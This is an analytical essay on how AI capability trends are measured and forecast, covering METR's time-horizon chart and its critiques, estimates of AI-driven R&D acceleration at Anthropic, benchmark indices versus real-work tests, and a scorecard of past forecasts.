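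In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It also listed three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, without giving their time horizons, and warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the best models. So the trend had few reliable new points for several months.

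METR published an update in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how far the trend depends on METR's choices. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. Allowing for this uncertainty in various ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

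So if errors affect short and long tasks alike, we know the slope of the trend much better than its level. ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that might affect them differently. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times on long tasks would be too short. METR would then have understated the horizons of the newest models compared with those of older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate.

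### When AI speeds up its own development

Part of the recent speed-up may come from AI systems helping to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing.

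The main public evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. A year would then have brought between about 16 months and three years of progress at the old pace.

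The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the data, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation METR offers for why this last figure is lower is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Poorly tuned small models once skewed the slope of a scaling law in a similar way.

The public models can also be read as showing a level shift, in which Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then rose at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out because they keep rising faster than the old trend after the jump. Including the latest of these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

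METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

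If AI speeds up research, the trend's slope changes, because each month of work yields more progress than before. Estimators usually discover a slope change only after their forecasts fail, and then have to guess the cause. In this case, analysts can observe the cause directly, for instance by tracking the share of experiments that AI agents run. They could also include it in the formula by replacing the date with the combined research effort of people and AI. COCOMO's ratings for tools and experience accounted for much of the drift in software productivity in the same way.

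Even when the cause of a trend is known, AI progress is harder to extrapolate than aircraft costs in one respect. Better AI systems may speed up the development of later ones, whereas a better F-16 did not make Lockheed's engineers faster. Suppose the time horizon doubles in 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After one year, the horizon is only about 1.4 times as long as it would be at a steady pace. Nobody could detect that gap from the chart, because it is smaller than the uncertainty in the level of the horizons. After two years, the horizon is about 14 times as long as it would be at a steady pace.

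Under this formula, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, so the pattern would have to break before then. Each doubling may also require more research than the last, which would offset some or all of the help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks as well.

Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that each point on the index represents the same gain in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, argues that no measure of AI ability works this way. A rise from 150 to 160 might not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. If points at the top of the index are easier to gain, progress could appear to accelerate while ability grows steadily.

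Epoch AI tested several measures for a break in the trend and found acceleration on three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both areas, where programs can check a model's answers. Those checks provide the signal for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML, but it had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed an acceleration.

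### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

An index is useful for forecasting only if a given score keeps the same meaning. Epoch AI tested this with work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, according to Epoch AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65% against the standards Epoch AI expects of human work.

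*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that the next versions were no longer level. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied on the ECI. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop after a first attempt.

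A gap of 17 points on so few tasks could partly be luck. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks (an invented figure), the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Seventeen points would be a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Also, all the tasks come from one research organization.

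A single index also hides different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores for the earlier versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Two models can therefore tie overall even when one is better at the work an employer needs.

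Benchmark scores have the same problem as lines of code in cost estimation, which stopped representing the same amount of work when AI agents wrote them. Epoch AI's results show that the same score can represent different abilities at a given time. Showing that a score's meaning changes over time would require repeated tests of real work, which Epoch AI has only begun.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from company data that the drift is already large. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can complete with an 80% chance of success in the companies' own research. Naam used ECI scores to estimate what METR's method would give for the same models, and got horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 1, he estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times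 OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes.

Part of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete. Naam lists this objection among the criticisms he received. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible, because the data don't exist or the idea doesn't work. A model then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that cuts the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5. If 20% were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon on that work.

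But if the models' curves have the same shape, a fixed share of impossible tasks lowers every model's horizon by the same factor, so it can't make the gap grow. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies. That slower growth is the better evidence for a change of measure, though it covers four months at one company. His comparison also relies on converting index scores into horizons beyond the range METR had measured at the time.

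### Objections and METR's replies

METR accepts many of the objections to its method but disputes the conclusions drawn from them. The most common objection is that nearly all its tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and using a computer, with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. These findings support using the trend for other fields, provided the forecaster has data on the horizon in each.

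Critics also object that the tasks are unrealistically tidy. METR agrees that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The human completion times are probably too long, because the professionals lacked the background an employee would have. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours.

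Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects that inference, arguing that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, as well as goals that no program can score.

One complaint is that a 50% chance of success is too low to be useful. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. The 50% and 80% trends are similar, and METR expects trends at higher reliability to be similar too. OpenAI's internal data give reason to doubt this assumption outside the benchmark.

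METR supports its exponential trend by comparing it with other curves on models up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth shows no sign of slowing and because small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings. Hirsch and Asher's learning curves, which flattened late, suggest that a good fit so far is weak evidence against a later bend. The 2025 comparison also came before most of the acceleration.

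In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) questions whether the time a task takes people is an even measure of its difficulty for AI. He refitted data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A modest improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one.

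Fithian's finding means that some of the fast growth while leading models passed through that range came from the tasks. It can't explain the later growth, from o3's 110 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, because he found that difficulty does rise with human time at those lengths. The horizon doubled about every 3.7 months during that later growth.

METR's November update addresses the objection about tidy tasks most directly, by adding work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has tested models on this work only once, so these results can't show a trend yet.

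### Forecasts that have come due

Some expert and crowd forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against results. In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest in which paid forecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected the best model to score 12.7%, and it scored 50.3%. On the MMLU exam questions they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on a test of image classifiers against deliberately altered pictures.

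In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Subject experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. A single unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecaster, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks in the tournament.

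Forecasters who worked from trends in 2025 and 2026 missed in both directions.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, score on the SWE-bench programming test by August 2025 | 85% | about 75% |
| Greenblatt, 50% time horizon by August 2025 | possibly 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Cotra, 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |
| Greenblatt, speed-up of AI research in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | about 2 times at Anthropic |
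| Horizon without written reasoning, by 2028 | 7 minutes | probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 |

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The LessWrong thread compared the scenario with results that August, including the SWE-bench score. One commenter read the scenario's chart as putting the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's. However, Mowshowitz places METR's finding on research speed several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

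The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. He estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. His later estimate for the speed-up of AI research, which Mowshowitz reports, was too low.

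The prediction about reasoning concerned models that have to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The forecasters fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026 and expected a time horizon of 30 minutes at the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* later found that GPT-6 Astra had nearly exhausted their tasks and was probably already near 30 minutes. The estimate is rough, ranging from 8 minutes to an hour.

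Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published the most complete forecast, with a range as well as a middle value. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that in January the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because the trend might have accelerated, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, she considered the forecast much too conservative.

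Cotra's adjustment was in the right direction but too small. Extending the four-month doubling trend from Opus 4.5's five hours would have given about 40 hours by November. In software estimation, experienced managers often beat uncalibrated formulas because they knew things the formulas left out. Here the recent trend did better than judgment, but a year earlier it would have overestimated GPT-5. Cotra's range did better than her middle value, since she expected an outcome as far out as one near 40 hours about one year in five.
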